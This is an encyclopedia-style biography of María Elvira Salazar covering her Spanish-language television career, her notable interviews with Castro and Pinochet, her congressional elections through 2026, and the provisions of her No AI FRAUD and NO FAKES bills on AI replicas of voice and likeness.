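# María Elvira Salazar: from Spanish-language television to Congress and bills on AI deepfakes

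## Her career in Spanish-language television

María Elvira Salazar (born November 1, 1961) is an American journalist and Republican politician who spent about 35 years as a reporter, anchor and talk-show host on Spanish-language television before entering Congress. She has represented Florida's 27th congressional district, in the Miami area, since January 2021, and narrowly won a fourth term in November 2026. Her work in Congress includes legislation on AI copies of people's voices and faces.

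Salazar is the daughter of Cuban exiles and a native of Little Havana, the Miami neighborhood where many refugees from Fidel Castro's government settled. She spent part of her childhood in Puerto Rico and grew up speaking Spanish and English. After Miami Dade College, she earned a bachelor's degree in communications from the University of Miami in 1983 and a master's in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School in 1995.

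### Networks and jobs

Salazar worked for Univision and Telemundo, the two big national Spanish-language networks in the United States. She also worked for four smaller outlets, CNN en Español, CNN Latino, and the Miami broadcasters América TeVé and Mega TV. CNN en Español is CNN's Spanish-language news channel, which broadcasts across Latin America and in the US. CNN Latino was a block of programs for Hispanic viewers in the US that CNN supplied to local stations from 2013 to 2014.

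Her first job, in 1983, was as a general assignment reporter at WLTV in Miami. The next year she became a political correspondent for the Spanish International Network, later renamed Univision. She moved to the White House and Pentagon beat in 1988, and in 1991 she became Univision's bureau chief for Central America, where she covered the end of the civil war in El Salvador.

Salazar then worked at Telemundo, but accounts differ on when and for how long. According to some biographies, she spent three decades there; according to others, she arrived in 1993 and left in 2002. Vote Smart, which compiles background on American politicians, lists her at Univision from 1983 to 1995 and at Telemundo from 1995 to 2004.

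Salazar worked at Telemundo for roughly a decade. She can't have been there for three, because she counts 35 years in the Spanish-language press in The Ripon Forum's *Ripon Profile of María Elvira Salazar*, which would leave only five for her other employers. She interviewed Castro for Telemundo in October 1995. Miami New Times describes her as a Telemundo host in 1998, when she interviewed Luis Posada Carriles, the anti-Castro militant whom many suspected of a string of bombings at Cuban hotels the year before. He told her, "I accept responsibility for any act in Cuban territory against the Havana regime." She was still Telemundo's top anchorwoman in 1999, according to a Miami Herald article by Oscar Corral that the blog post *Maria Elvira Confronta* (2005) quotes at length. By November 2003 she had a show on WDLP-22, a local Miami station, so Vote Smart's end date of 2004 for Telemundo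 is too late unless she was working for both at once. It is unclear whether she started at Telemundo in 1993 or 1995, since Vote Smart lists her at Harvard for exactly those two years.

According to biographies, she was also Telemundo's senior political correspondent in Cuba for part of this time. But in 2018 she complained that the Cuban government had not let her onto the island to report, so she may have covered Cuba mostly from outside it.

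After Telemundo, she hosted her own political shows in Miami. The first was *María Elvira Confronta* ("María Elvira Confronts"), which biographies say aired on América TeVé from 2002. In 2006, Spanish Broadcasting System bought a Key West station and turned it into Mega TV, where she hosted *Polos Opuestos* ("Polar Opposites"), a debate program she later renamed *María Elvira Live!*. She worked at CNN Latino in 2013 and 2014, then returned to Mega TV in 2016 to anchor the evening news. Vote Smart lists her at Mega TV continuously from 2004 to 2017, which omits the CNN Latino job and starts two years before the channel had that name.

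Her work at CNN is the least clear part of this record. Her official biographies list CNN en Español. Vote Smart lists CNN Latino and, separately, a job at CNN from 1988 to 1990, when, according to other accounts, she was covering Washington for Univision. CNN en Español did not launch as a channel until 1997, so the earlier job cannot have been at a channel of that name.

America250's *Representative Maria Elvira Salazar*, a profile from the body organizing the country's 250th anniversary, calls her a "five-time Emmy Award-winning journalist", and Vote Smart and The Ripon Forum repeat the number. Press coverage of her first campaign connected the awards to reports on Nicaragua, Cuba and the Dominican Republic. None of these accounts gives a year, a program title or the awarding body, so it is unclear whether she won regional Emmys, which the television academy's chapters give for local work,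 or national ones, which a separate competition gives for network news. Five Emmys is plausible for a career like hers, but the figure rests on biographies that mostly share the same wording.

### Fidel Castro, 1995

Salazar had been seeking an interview with Castro for several years when he came to New York in October 1995 for the fiftieth anniversary of the United Nations. According to her account in the Miami Herald's *Cuban-American journalist condemns political ad showcasing interview with Fidel Castro*, Roberto Robaina, then Cuba's foreign minister, told her he could only invite her to a reception Castro would attend. She went and asked Castro herself, and he agreed. They recorded the hour-long interview at the Cuban mission to the UN.

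Salazar says her questions to Castro were "very tough" and covered the shortages of the "Special Period" (the economic collapse that followed the loss of Soviet subsidies), calls for elections, and the American fugitives Cuba was sheltering. Barrera Rivera (2021), an admirer of Castro writing for a site that supports the Cuban government, lists human rights, free expression, political prisoners, multi-party politics and migration among the subjects. He writes that she brought up dissidents near the end, and that Castro answered that dissidence was a profession that the United States paid for.

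Barrera Rivera, whose piece is a tribute, claims that Castro charmed her completely. He writes that she kept calling Castro *comandante* and tilted her face toward him "in a devoted way". Stephen Marks, a Republican who used clips of the interview in a 2018 attack ad against her, similarly said she "sucked up to Castro". Salazar says she used *comandante* to avoid calling Castro president, and that another phrase in the clips, "un revolucionario por excelencia", introduced a question that the ad left out. In a television interview quoted in the Miami Herald's *Old Fidel Castro interview haunts Cuban-American journalist's congressional campaign*, she said she had tried to play the Castro interview "down the middle".

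Both things are probably true. Even a writer with every reason to belittle her says she raised political prisoners and elections with Castro face to face, which is good evidence that she did. Her cordial manner is on tape. Manner mattered a lot in Miami, where the immigration lawyer Magda Montiel Davis had received death threats about a year earlier after television showed her kissing Castro.

The interview became the centerpiece of Salazar's reputation. America250's profile calls her "the only US Spanish-language journalist to ever interview the tyrant one-on-one", but the evidence supports only that she was the first, by her own account. The qualifier "Spanish-language" is necessary because Dan Rather of CBS interviewed Castro on the same New York trip, as well as in 1979 and 1985, according to Dan Rather Journalist's *The Last Revolutionary*. The best support for her being first is her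 own 1995 introduction, quoted by Barrera Rivera, in which she thanked Castro for speaking on Spanish-language television in the United States for the first time. That doesn't rule out interviews by other Spanish-language journalists in the two decades before Castro died. The biographical note to *Interview with Maria Elvira Salazar*, in a Harvard Law School journal, matches the America250 text almost word for word but omits "only".

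### Alarcón and Mas Canosa, 1996

In early September 1996, a year later, Salazar took part in the broadcast of a debate between Ricardo Alarcón, the president of Cuba's National Assembly, and Jorge Mas Canosa, the founder of the Cuban American National Foundation, the main lobby of the anti-Castro exiles. The two sides did not normally speak to each other in public. Cubaencuentro, a magazine of Cuban culture and politics, noted at the time that this was the first public discussion of the nation's future between a representative of the government and one from exile. The two men discussed Cuba's present and future, including what would happen if the country ever held multi-party elections. Viewers in more than twenty countries in Europe and the Americas could watch the debate, but people in Cuba could not.

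Salazar's exact role in the event is a little unclear. The Miami Herald says she moderated it, while other accounts describe her as one of two Hispanic journalists who took part. Both could be true if the two journalists moderated it together. The magazine's note doesn't name either of them.

### Augusto Pinochet, 2003

Her interview with the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had greater consequences than any of her other journalism, though she did not want them.

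Salazar spent years trying to get an interview with Pinochet. In 1999 he was under house arrest in London while Spain sought his extradition for human rights crimes. Corral reported that Salazar got into the house with his grandson and had her picture taken with Pinochet, but Scotland Yard would not let her bring in a video camera. She kept calling the family until they agreed to an interview in Santiago. She told Corral that they agreed mainly because she was a Cuban American from Miami, and that Pinochet believed Cuban exiles understood his role in keeping Chile from becoming another Cuba.

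Salazar interviewed Augusto Pinochet at his home in November 2003, and WDLP-22 showed the interview on the 24th, the day before he turned 88. His wife and his daughter Jacqueline sat in and helped with the replies, according to MercoPress' *Pinochet at 88, no regrets and defiant as ever* (2003). Salazar asked how he saw himself, what he would have done differently and whether he had regrets. Pinochet said that he saw himself as an angel, and that he had never wanted to be a dictator or ordered anyone killed. He blamed any excesses on subordinates. He also said his opponents should ask him for forgiveness, rather than the reverse, because they had tried to assassinate him in 1986.

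Pinochet's remarks outraged many Chileans, but it mattered more legally that he was able to make them, because Chilean courts had stopped an earlier prosecution on the ground that he had dementia. Franklin (2003) reported in the Guardian's *Pinochet Interview Revives Trial Hope* that Juan Guzmán, the judge who had been trying to prosecute him, asked for a copy nine days after the broadcast. Pinochet's children argued publicly about who had advised him so badly. In May 2004 the Santiago Court of Appeals voted 14 to 9 to lift his immunity as a former president, which surprised lawyers on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Lifts Immunity for Pinochet*. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August, and The Vindicator's *Judge questions Pinochet on disappearances* attributes that decision at least partly to the interview.

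Guzmán still had to decide whether Pinochet was fit for trial, and he had three doctors examine him in September 2004. Two neurologists, one appointed by the court (Jorge Tapia) and one by the defense, diagnosed moderate vascular dementia and thought him unfit. The psychiatrist for the victims' side, Martín Cordero, disagreed. Guzmán then called Tapia back to discuss Salazar's broadcast, with Cordero also present, and the two doctors drew different conclusions about Pinochet's condition from the tape.

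Tapia pointed out that this was an edited press interview, not a medical test. Pinochet was slow and sometimes lost the thread, and at times Salazar led him to an answer. In Tapia's view, a person with dementia could have replied exactly as he did. Cordero thought the interview was enormously complex and called Pinochet's performance incompatible with dementia. Salazar jumped from subject to subject and kept trying to get him to say something nasty about other politicians, which he kept avoiding. When she mentioned 45 years in connection with Castro, he told her to add five for the fighting beforehand.

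Guzmán (2004), in *Proceso a Pinochet*, then explained how he chose between them. Under Chile's code of criminal procedure, two experts who fully agree can be sufficient proof of a fact, but only if no other expert contradicts them. Because Cordero had done so, the judge was free to weigh the medical opinions against the rest of the evidence. He relied on Pinochet's answers when Guzmán questioned him about the case, Pinochet's answers to another judge about his accounts at Riggs Bank in Washington, and the Salazar interview. Guzmán concluded from the interview that Pinochet understood economics, politics and family matters, and had the tact to avoid discussing heads of state. He attributed Pinochet's slowness to age.

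The defense objected that the station had heavily edited the tape and repeated whole passages. Guzmán accepted this, but wrote that the words still came from Pinochet's mouth and in Pinochet's voice.

On December 13, 2004, Guzmán indicted Pinochet for nine kidnappings and one killing under Operation Condor, the joint campaign of South American military governments against their opponents, and put him under house arrest. In his 50-page ruling, he credited the general with "impeccable logic", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pinochet Competent, Must Stand Trial, Judge Rules* (2004). Guzmán called Salazar's interview "one of the elements taken into consideration", according to the BBC's *Chilean judge indicts Pinochet* (2004). A Supreme Court spokesman went further and told Corral that jailing Pinochet would have been difficult without it. The spokesman seems closer to the truth. The interview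 was only one of three exhibits, but it had also helped to get Pinochet's immunity lifted before Guzmán questioned him in the Condor case.

Salazar was unhappy. "I did not want to cause him problems," she told Corral, adding that her role was to inform, not to persecute the people she interviewed. She wrote to Pinochet's lawyers that he had been incoherent so often that the interview had needed extensive editing. She says she wrote because they had called to ask what he had been like, but Eduardo Contreras, a lawyer for the victims, said she had set out to help Pinochet "but ended up sinking him". Whatever her motive, the letter is awkward for her, because if the editing made a confused man look lucid, it misled her viewers. Her remarks about the editing had already come up at the doctors' hearing, where Cordero dismissed them, saying that any sick man of that age needs breaks.

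The Supreme Court agreed in January 2005 that Pinochet was fit for trial, according to 4NI's *Pinochet declared fit to stand trial* (2005). That finding didn't last, and by July the courts were contradicting one another about his mental fitness, as Anderson (2005) reported from Santiago in *Pinochet Mentally Fit for Trial*. In December, an appeals panel allowed another case to proceed. Three earlier sets of human rights charges in five years had all failed because of his health, according to JURIST's *Chile court says Pinochet fit to stand trial on rights charges* (2005). Pinochet died a year later without a conviction.

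## Her elections and committee seats in the House

Salazar has run in Florida's 27th congressional district five times. She lost in 2018, won the next three elections by growing margins, and narrowly won in 2026.

| Year | Democratic opponent | Salazar | Opponent | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Donna Shalala | 45.8% | 51.8% | Lost by 15,155 |
| 2020 | Donna Shalala | 51.4% | 48.6% | Won by 9,383 |
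| 2022 | Annette Taddeo | 57.3% | 42.7% | Won by 34,634 |
| 2024 | Lucia Baez-Geller | 60.4% | 39.6% | Won by 68,451 |
| 2026 | Eliott Rodriguez | 50.2% | 49.8% | Won by 1,086 (unofficial recount) |

### 2018: a primary about Castro, then a loss

The seat came open because Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Cuban-born Republican who had represented part of Miami in the House since 1989, announced in April 2017 that she would retire. It looked hard for Republicans to hold because Hillary Clinton had beaten Donald Trump there by almost 20 points in 2016, her best result in any district represented by a House Republican. But Ros-Lehtinen had won by almost 10 points on the same day, so clearly many voters were willing to split their tickets for a Republican they knew.

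Salazar was already famous in Miami. The Miami Herald reported in January 2018 that Ros-Lehtinen had met with her. Ros-Lehtinen said the district was "totally winnable for the right candidate", which Salazar could be. Salazar entered the race in March.

Her main rival in the Republican primary, county commissioner Bruno Barreiro, criticized her for calling Castro *comandante* in the 1995 interview and for saying on Fox News in 2016 that Barack Obama's opening to Cuba was "noble". Salazar called his advertising "defamatory" and described herself as "one of the staunchest, most hardest critics of the Cuban Revolution". She beat Barreiro by about 15 points on August 28.

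She differed from the typical Republican candidate that year. She supported a carbon tax that Carlos Curbelo, then a Republican congressman, had proposed and many others in the party had rejected, and she said Trump had used "pretty insensitive words". But she joined Senator Marco Rubio in suggesting a review of birthright citizenship, citing alleged abuse by foreign visitors.

Her Democratic opponent was Donna Shalala, who had been Bill Clinton's health secretary and then president of the University of Miami. The two debated only in Spanish, which Shalala did not speak, so she used an interpreter. A month before the election, polls had Salazar tied or slightly ahead, but she lost by six points. That was still a fairly good result in a district that Hillary Clinton had won by almost 20. An independent, Mayra Joli, took 2.5% of the vote, less than half of Shalala's margin. In August 2019,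 Salazar announced that she would run against Shalala again.

### 2020: the rematch and the argument over socialism

Trump endorsed Salazar for 2020, but the Cook Political Report, which forecasts House races, rated the seat "Likely Democratic". Salazar won by 2.8 points. Shalala got 36,000 more votes than when she won two years earlier, but Salazar's total rose by more than 60,000.

Salazar's campaign had tied Shalala to socialism. This charge is much more damaging in Miami than in most of the country, because many families there fled governments that call themselves socialist. Shalala said she lost because the attacks worked among Cuban Americans. She had once called herself a "pragmatic socialist", which made the attacks easier.

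That explanation is probably right about the message, but Shalala's "pragmatic socialist" remark can't account for much of the swing. Trump, who also campaigned against socialism, did much better in the same neighborhoods than he had in 2016. Within the boundaries used since the 2022 election, Clinton won the district by 17 points in 2016 and Trump won it by a fraction of a point in 2020, and Shalala's remark can hardly have moved the presidential vote. Salazar did have some appeal of her own, since she won while Joe Biden narrowly carried the district as it was then drawn. That may have come from her three decades on Spanish-language television or from facing an opponent who needed an interpreter, but the results don't show how much each mattered.

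In 2018 a fellow Republican tried to beat Salazar by portraying her as soft on Castro, and in 2020 she used much the same kind of charge to beat a Democrat.

Salazar was in quarantine for COVID-19 when the new House met in January 2021. She missed the January 6 vote on certifying Biden's election and took her oath on January 12. That day she voted against asking the vice president to remove Trump under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, and the next day she voted against impeaching him. But in February she was one of 11 Republicans who voted to take away Marjorie Taylor Greene's committee seats, and in May one of 35 who voted for an independent commission on the attack on the Capitol.

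She had also criticized Shalala for violating the STOCK Act, which requires members of Congress to disclose their stock trades. In June 2022 Business Insider reported that Salazar appeared to have violated the law herself by not properly disclosing an exchange of shares in the healthcare company Cano Health worth up to $500,000.

### 2022 and 2024: safer, and not mainly because of the map

Salazar won easily in 2022 and 2024. Part of the improvement could have come from Florida's redistricting after the 2020 census, which moved Miami Beach out of the 27th District and added inland suburbs, including parts of Westchester and Fontainebleau.

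The new map helped Salazar slightly. Clinton led by almost 20 points in the old district and would have led by 17 in the new one, which suggests the map added about three points to a Republican's margin. Salazar's margin grew by almost 12 points between 2020 and 2022, so most of the change came from voters. They were also moving toward other Republicans. In 2022, Ron DeSantis won 58% of the district's vote for governor and Rubio won 57% for the Senate, almost exactly Salazar's share. In 2024, she won 60.4% in the district to Trump's 57%.

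### 2026: breaking with Trump and surviving a recount

In 2026, Salazar ran against Eliott Rodriguez, a Cuban American Democrat and, like her, a former television journalist. He had anchored at Miami's CBS station and called the president's immigration policy inhumane, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Maria Elvira Salazar wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026).

Trump had endorsed Salazar in February and told voters she would "NEVER LET YOU DOWN". On September 17 she released an advertisement filmed in front of the White House. "Mr. President, some of your immigration enforcement efforts have gone too far," she said, adding that the Hispanics who had helped elect him felt betrayed. Lee (2026), in *Trump-Backed Republican Congresswoman Says the President’s Immigration Crackdown Has Gone ‘Too Far’*, also reports that she told Trump he could be to immigration what Lincoln was to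 slavery and Reagan was to communism. She said she wasn't asking for amnesty.

Salazar supported the complaint with a figure, credited to the Deportation Data Project, showing that half of the immigrants Immigration and Customs Enforcement detained in July had no criminal convictions or pending charges. A few days later she told CBS's *Face the Nation* that some of Trump's advisers were "compromising his legacy", but wouldn't say which ones. She said she was "forewarning" the president, not attacking him.

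Florida had already held its primaries on August 18, so Trump could no longer back a Republican challenger to Salazar, as he had done against other members of his party who broke with him. At first he criticized the ad but kept his endorsement, according to *Trump Responds to Salazar Advertisement Blasting His Immigration Approach* (Arcand, 2026). He said that she "got a little bit soft on the border" and would not have won without him.

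Some of Trump's supporters were much angrier and called for the deportation of Salazar, who was born in Miami. *Trump Amplifies Calls to Oust MAGA Rep in Furious Posting Spree* (Esposito, 2026) reported that Trump reposted at least 14 messages against her on the night of September 26. One urged Republicans to "primary her in two years". He still did not withdraw the endorsement.

On election night, November 3, Salazar led by about 1,100 votes. Florida requires a machine recount when the margin is half a percentage point or less, and the secretary of state ordered one. Rodriguez asked a federal court to stop Alina Garcia, the county's Republican elections supervisor, from overseeing the review, citing doubts about her impartiality and a possible conflict of interest. Garcia refused to step aside, and a judge denied Rodriguez's request on November 9.

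The recount changed almost nothing. The unofficial totals were 124,519 for Salazar and 123,433 for Rodriguez, a margin of 1,086 votes, or 0.44 points, according to Riski (2026), in *Recount confirms Salazar’s narrow reelection to South Florida House seat*. Florida requires a hand recount of disputed ballots when the margin is a quarter of a point or less, so this race did not qualify. The Associated Press called it on the evening of November 10, a week after the election. The 50.2% in NewsRadio WFLA's *Salazar Prevails After Recount, Retains Florida’s 27th District Seat* (2026) comes from the same unofficial count, and the certified margin could differ by a few votes.

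Salazar said "we prevailed because we LISTENED". In a race this close, the ad may well have saved her, but the results don't show that it did. Her share of the vote fell by about 10 points from 2024, while the share for Republican House candidates across Florida fell by about seven. Her drop could have been larger because immigration enforcement hurt Republicans more in her district, which is almost three-quarters Hispanic. If so, she might have done even worse without the ad. Florida also adopted another new congressional map in spring 2026, so comparisons with 2024 are not exact.

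### Committees and party posts

The House does most of its detailed work on bills in committees, and a member's seats largely determine which subjects she can influence. Salazar has sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee since entering the House. She also sat on Small Business for her first two terms, then moved to Financial Services.

| Congress | House majority | Committees | Senior post |
|---|---|---|---|
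| 117th (2021–2022) | Democratic | Foreign Affairs, Small Business | Ranking member, Small Business Subcommittee on Contracting and Infrastructure |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Republican | Foreign Affairs, Small Business | Chair, Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on the Western Hemisphere |
| 119th (2025–2026) | Republican | Foreign Affairs, Financial Services | Chair, Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on the Western Hemisphere |

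A ranking member is the senior member from the minority party. Vote Smart's listing of her as ranking member on contracting from "2021-Present" must be out of date, because Republicans have held the majority since 2023. It also lists her on subcommittees for the Western Hemisphere and the Middle East during her first term, and on two other Small Business panels, one for innovation and workforce development and one for underserved and rural businesses.

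Salazar is an assistant whip for her party, helping its leaders count and gather votes. She has also co-chaired several caucuses, including one against foreign corruption. Caucuses are voluntary groups with no formal power over bills.

The Western Hemisphere chair is the most important of these posts, and it suits her background. The subcommittee covers Latin America and the Caribbean, including Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, which matter a great deal to Miami voters. As chair, she can choose the subjects of hearings and question officials in public, which is fairly similar to her old job in television, but she can't get a bill to the House floor on her own.

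One of her bills in this area is the FORCE Act, which would keep Cuba on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism until a transition government was in power there. It went to the Foreign Affairs Committee, where she had a vote and some seniority. Her Crucial Communism Teaching Act, which would provide high schools with teaching materials on communism, went to the education committee. She introduced it in September 2023, and the House passed it in December 2024 even though she did not sit on that committee. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later without Senate action.

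### How a bill gets through, and where her AI bills went

When a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to the committee that covers its subject, in practice on the advice of the nonpartisan parliamentarian. The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a hearing, or a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. The chair doesn't have to do either, and most bills stop there. Members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but they need 218 signatures, a majority of the whole House.

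Salazar has never sat on either of the two committees that received her main AI bills. The Judiciary Committee received the No AI FRAUD Act and the House version of the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over copies of their voices and likenesses. The Energy and Commerce Committee received her version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on nonconsensual intimate imagery. As a nonmember, she could recruit cosponsors, testify and lobby the chairs, but she couldn't offer amendments or vote at a markup.

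Both chambers have to pass the same text before it can go to the president, so sponsors often arrange a companion bill, with the same or similar text, in the other chamber. This lets the House and Senate work on a proposal at the same time and shows that there is interest in both. Only one of the two bills needs to become law, so a House member can spend years on a proposal and see the senator's bill signed, as happened to Salazar with TAKE IT DOWN.

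The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass it without a recorded vote, and it passes if nobody objects. Party leaders usually check with every office beforehand. The process is very fast for bills that no senator minds enough to stop, such as TAKE IT DOWN. If anyone objects, the bill's supporters have to find floor time and often 60 votes to end debate.

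### The Dignity Act

Immigration was Salazar's signature issue in Congress well before the 2026 ad. She introduced the Dignity Act in 2022 and reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025 with Veronica Escobar, a Texas Democrat. The 2025 version would let immigrants who had lived in the US without legal status since before 2021 apply to stay and work for seven years. They would have to pass a criminal background check and pay any taxes they owed, plus $7,000 in restitution. Their status would be renewable but would not lead to citizenship. People brought to the country as children would have a separate route to permanent residence. The bill would also tighten border security and make employers check that new workers are legally allowed to work. It has not become law, and opponents on the right call it an amnesty, while many Democrats want a path to citizenship for more people.

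### After January 2027

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the majority party holds every committee and subcommittee chair. Salazar will therefore no longer chair the Western Hemisphere subcommittee. She could become the subcommittee's ranking member if her party chooses her, with some staff and a prominent place at hearings, but a Democrat would set the agenda. House Republicans generally limit members to three consecutive terms as chair or ranking member of a subcommittee, and she has served two. She could also lose committee seats, because the parties renegotiate the number of places on each committee after every election, and the new minority usually gets fewer.

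Any of her bills that have not become law will expire when this Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. NO FAKES and the Dignity Act would then need new bill numbers, committee referrals and lists of cosponsors. TAKE IT DOWN is already law, so it won't be affected.

The loss of the majority probably matters less for NO FAKES than for most Republican bills. The bill has had Democratic cosponsors from the start, and one of them could introduce it in the new House with Salazar as the leading Republican. That would improve its chances with a Democratic Judiciary chair, though Salazar would get less of the credit. Escobar could do the same with the Dignity Act, but a Democratic majority may prefer to write its own immigration bill.

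## Her bills on AI copies of voice and likeness

Salazar has sponsored four House bills to give people a federal right to control AI copies of their voices and faces. The first was the No AI FRAUD Act in January 2024, and the other three were versions of the NO FAKES Act. None has become law.

### How she came to the subject

Salazar's first bill listed four cases of AI imitation in its findings. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. That October Tom Hanks warned his followers about a dental plan advertisement that used an AI copy of him. Another song that fall imitated Bad Bunny, Daddy Yankee and Justin Bieber. The fourth case involved fake nude images of high school girls in Westfield, New Jersey.

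Existing law dealt with these cases badly. Copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a singer's voice, so a newly generated imitation may not infringe it. The closest remedy is the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. But there is no federal right of publicity, and state protections vary, especially for digital replicas and for the dead, according to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*. In July 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law.

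In October 2023, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis published a draft of the NO FAKES Act, a bill on AI copies of voice and likeness. Salazar and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the No AI FRAUD Act in the House on January 10, 2024, with support from the music industry.

"It's time for bad actors using AI to face the music," Salazar said in her office's *Salazar Introduces the No AI Fraud Act* (2024). She said the bill would fill a hole in the law and let artists and other citizens protect their work and their "fundamental individuality online". When announcing the later bills, her office also appealed to the interests of artists and ordinary victims. The announcements don't mention her own years on television.

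The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, honored Salazar and Coons at its annual lobbying event in Washington on April 21, 2026. She spoke about American cultural diplomacy in the Cold War and exiles who used music "to preserve truth under oppression", according to her office's *Rep. María Elvira Salazar Honored at GRAMMYS On The Hill* (2026). That summary doesn't connect the bills to her television career either. The academy had made NO FAKES a top lobbying priority, so the honor was partly a way to thank an ally.

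### The No AI FRAUD Act

The No AI FRAUD Act (H.R. 6943) would have given everyone a property right in their own likeness and voice. The right would have lasted at least ten years after death, and its owner could have sold it outright. Anyone who knowingly published an unauthorized copy would have owed at least $5,000 per violation, and anyone offering a service mainly for copying particular people's voices or likenesses would have owed at least $50,000.

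The bill covered any "replica, imitation, or approximation" of a person's likeness made or altered with digital technology, whether or not it looked real. Elizabeth Nolan Brown argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this could outlaw parodies and political cartoons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said the definition could cover even pictures of your own child.

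Salazar's answer was to include a First Amendment defense in the bill. Courts would have weighed the public's interest in a use against the owner's interest in the voice or likeness, considering, for example, whether the use was commercial. The defense would have protected some speakers, but only after someone had sued them, and they could not have been very sure beforehand that it would succeed.

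The Judiciary Committee never voted on the bill, and it expired in January 2025. Its breadth can't have helped, but it probably failed mainly because its sponsors had switched to another bill. In September 2024, Salazar, Dean and the other early backers introduced the Senate's NO FAKES Act in the House. In *Salazar Introduces the NO FAKES Act* (2024), published by her office, Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, welcomed the change and said the two chambers were "now aligned".

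### Three versions of NO FAKES

| House bill | Introduced | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9551 | September 12, 2024 | Replaced the No AI FRAUD Act with the Senate's text: a narrower definition of a copy, listed exceptions for news and satire, and notice and takedown |
| H.R. 2794 | April 9, 2025 | Added automatic removal of repeat uploads, subpoenas to identify posters, and liability for tools designed to copy particular people |
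| H.R. 8915 | May 20, 2026 | Added a counter-notice, exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for digital platforms |

The 2024 bill made the biggest improvement for free speech by covering only "highly realistic" computer-generated copies, which would exclude an ordinary political cartoon.

The 2025 changes helped technology companies more than it might appear. Under the 2024 bill, someone could be liable just for producing a digital replica without permission, while the later versions cover making one public. The changes also gave clearer protection to companies that offer general-purpose AI tools.

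Salazar said in May 2026 that "you own your identity—not Big Tech". But her office's *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2026) lists YouTube, TikTok, OpenAI and IBM among the bill's supporters, along with Disney and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The bill mostly puts liability on people who publish fakes and sites that refuse to remove them, so it's easy to see why AI companies would accept it.

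Glazier cited a poll in which 92% of Americans were concerned about the effects of deepfakes. The poll is good evidence that people dislike deepfakes, but not that they support this bill's way of removing them.

The U.S. House's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, six of them Democrats. The Senate companion bill started with eight sponsors from each party, including both of Florida's Republican senators.

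### The right, and how long it lasts

The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the companion bill in June 2026. The amended version (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026) has advanced further than any of the other proposals.

It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. Either the person did not perform or appear in the recording or image, or they did and the copy materially changed the fundamental character of their performance or appearance. Authorized remixing and sampling don't count.

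Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorize digital replicas of themselves. Nobody could sell it outright while alive, or lose it in bankruptcy, which is a big change from the No AI FRAUD Act. People could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses. For minors, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the license. These limits would not apply to licenses under union contracts that cover digital replicas.

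The right would pass to a person's heirs and last for ten years after death. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they had made authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years.

Musicians and actors can meet that condition very easily, because the committee added a clause that counts a recording or film still on sale as public use. Elvis Presley died in 1977, but his recordings still sell, so his estate could probably register the right soon after the law took effect and keep renewing it until 2047. The family of someone who left no such work would usually lose the right after ten years.

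### Who would be liable

People and companies could be liable for making an unauthorized digital replica available to the public. They could also be liable for offering a product or service primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people, or marketed for that purpose. They would not be liable for offering a general-purpose image or voice generator just because someone used it to make a fake.

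Making a replica and keeping it private would not violate the committee's version of the bill. Salazar's office, however, says the bill lets people act against those who "create" replicas, and a law firm's summary (Donaldson, 2026) says it covers people who "produce or distribute" them.

An individual who posts a replica would be liable only if they knew it was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Platforms that host other people's uploads would generally be liable only after receiving a valid notice or a court order. The bill would count as an intellectual property law, so platforms could not use Section 230, which shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post.

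Labeling a video as AI-generated or unauthorized would not be a defense. But someone who generated a face resembling a real person would not be liable if the resemblance was purely coincidental and the real person either was not publicly known or had a likeness with no commercial value.

A successful plaintiff could collect actual losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed sum if that was greater:

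| Who published the replica | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that had tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that had not | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company or organization | $25,000 per work |

If a platform ignored the takedown rules and a fake song spread across it, the platform would owe $100,000 in fixed damages for 20 copies and would reach the $750,000 cap at 150. Displays and transmissions count as well as copies, so 150 plays of a single upload might be enough to reach the cap.

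The scale is also odd at the low end, where this platform would owe $20,000 for four copies, less than the $25,000 that a platform acting in good faith would owe for one work. But a platform that removed the song properly after a notice would normally owe nothing.

The bill would override future state laws protecting voices and likenesses from digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. But it would keep state replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025, and state laws of any date on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. These exceptions would leave in place quite a lot of the "patchwork of state laws" for which Salazar's office promised "a nationwide solution" in 2024.

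### Takedowns and counter-notices

To start the takedown process, the person in the replica, or someone acting for them, would send the platform a written notice. They would identify the material and state a good-faith belief that it was unauthorized and that no exception applied. They could sign the notice electronically.

The platform would then have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" to be sure of avoiding liability. Sites built around user uploads would also have to find and remove later uploads of the same file, using a digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular piece of material.

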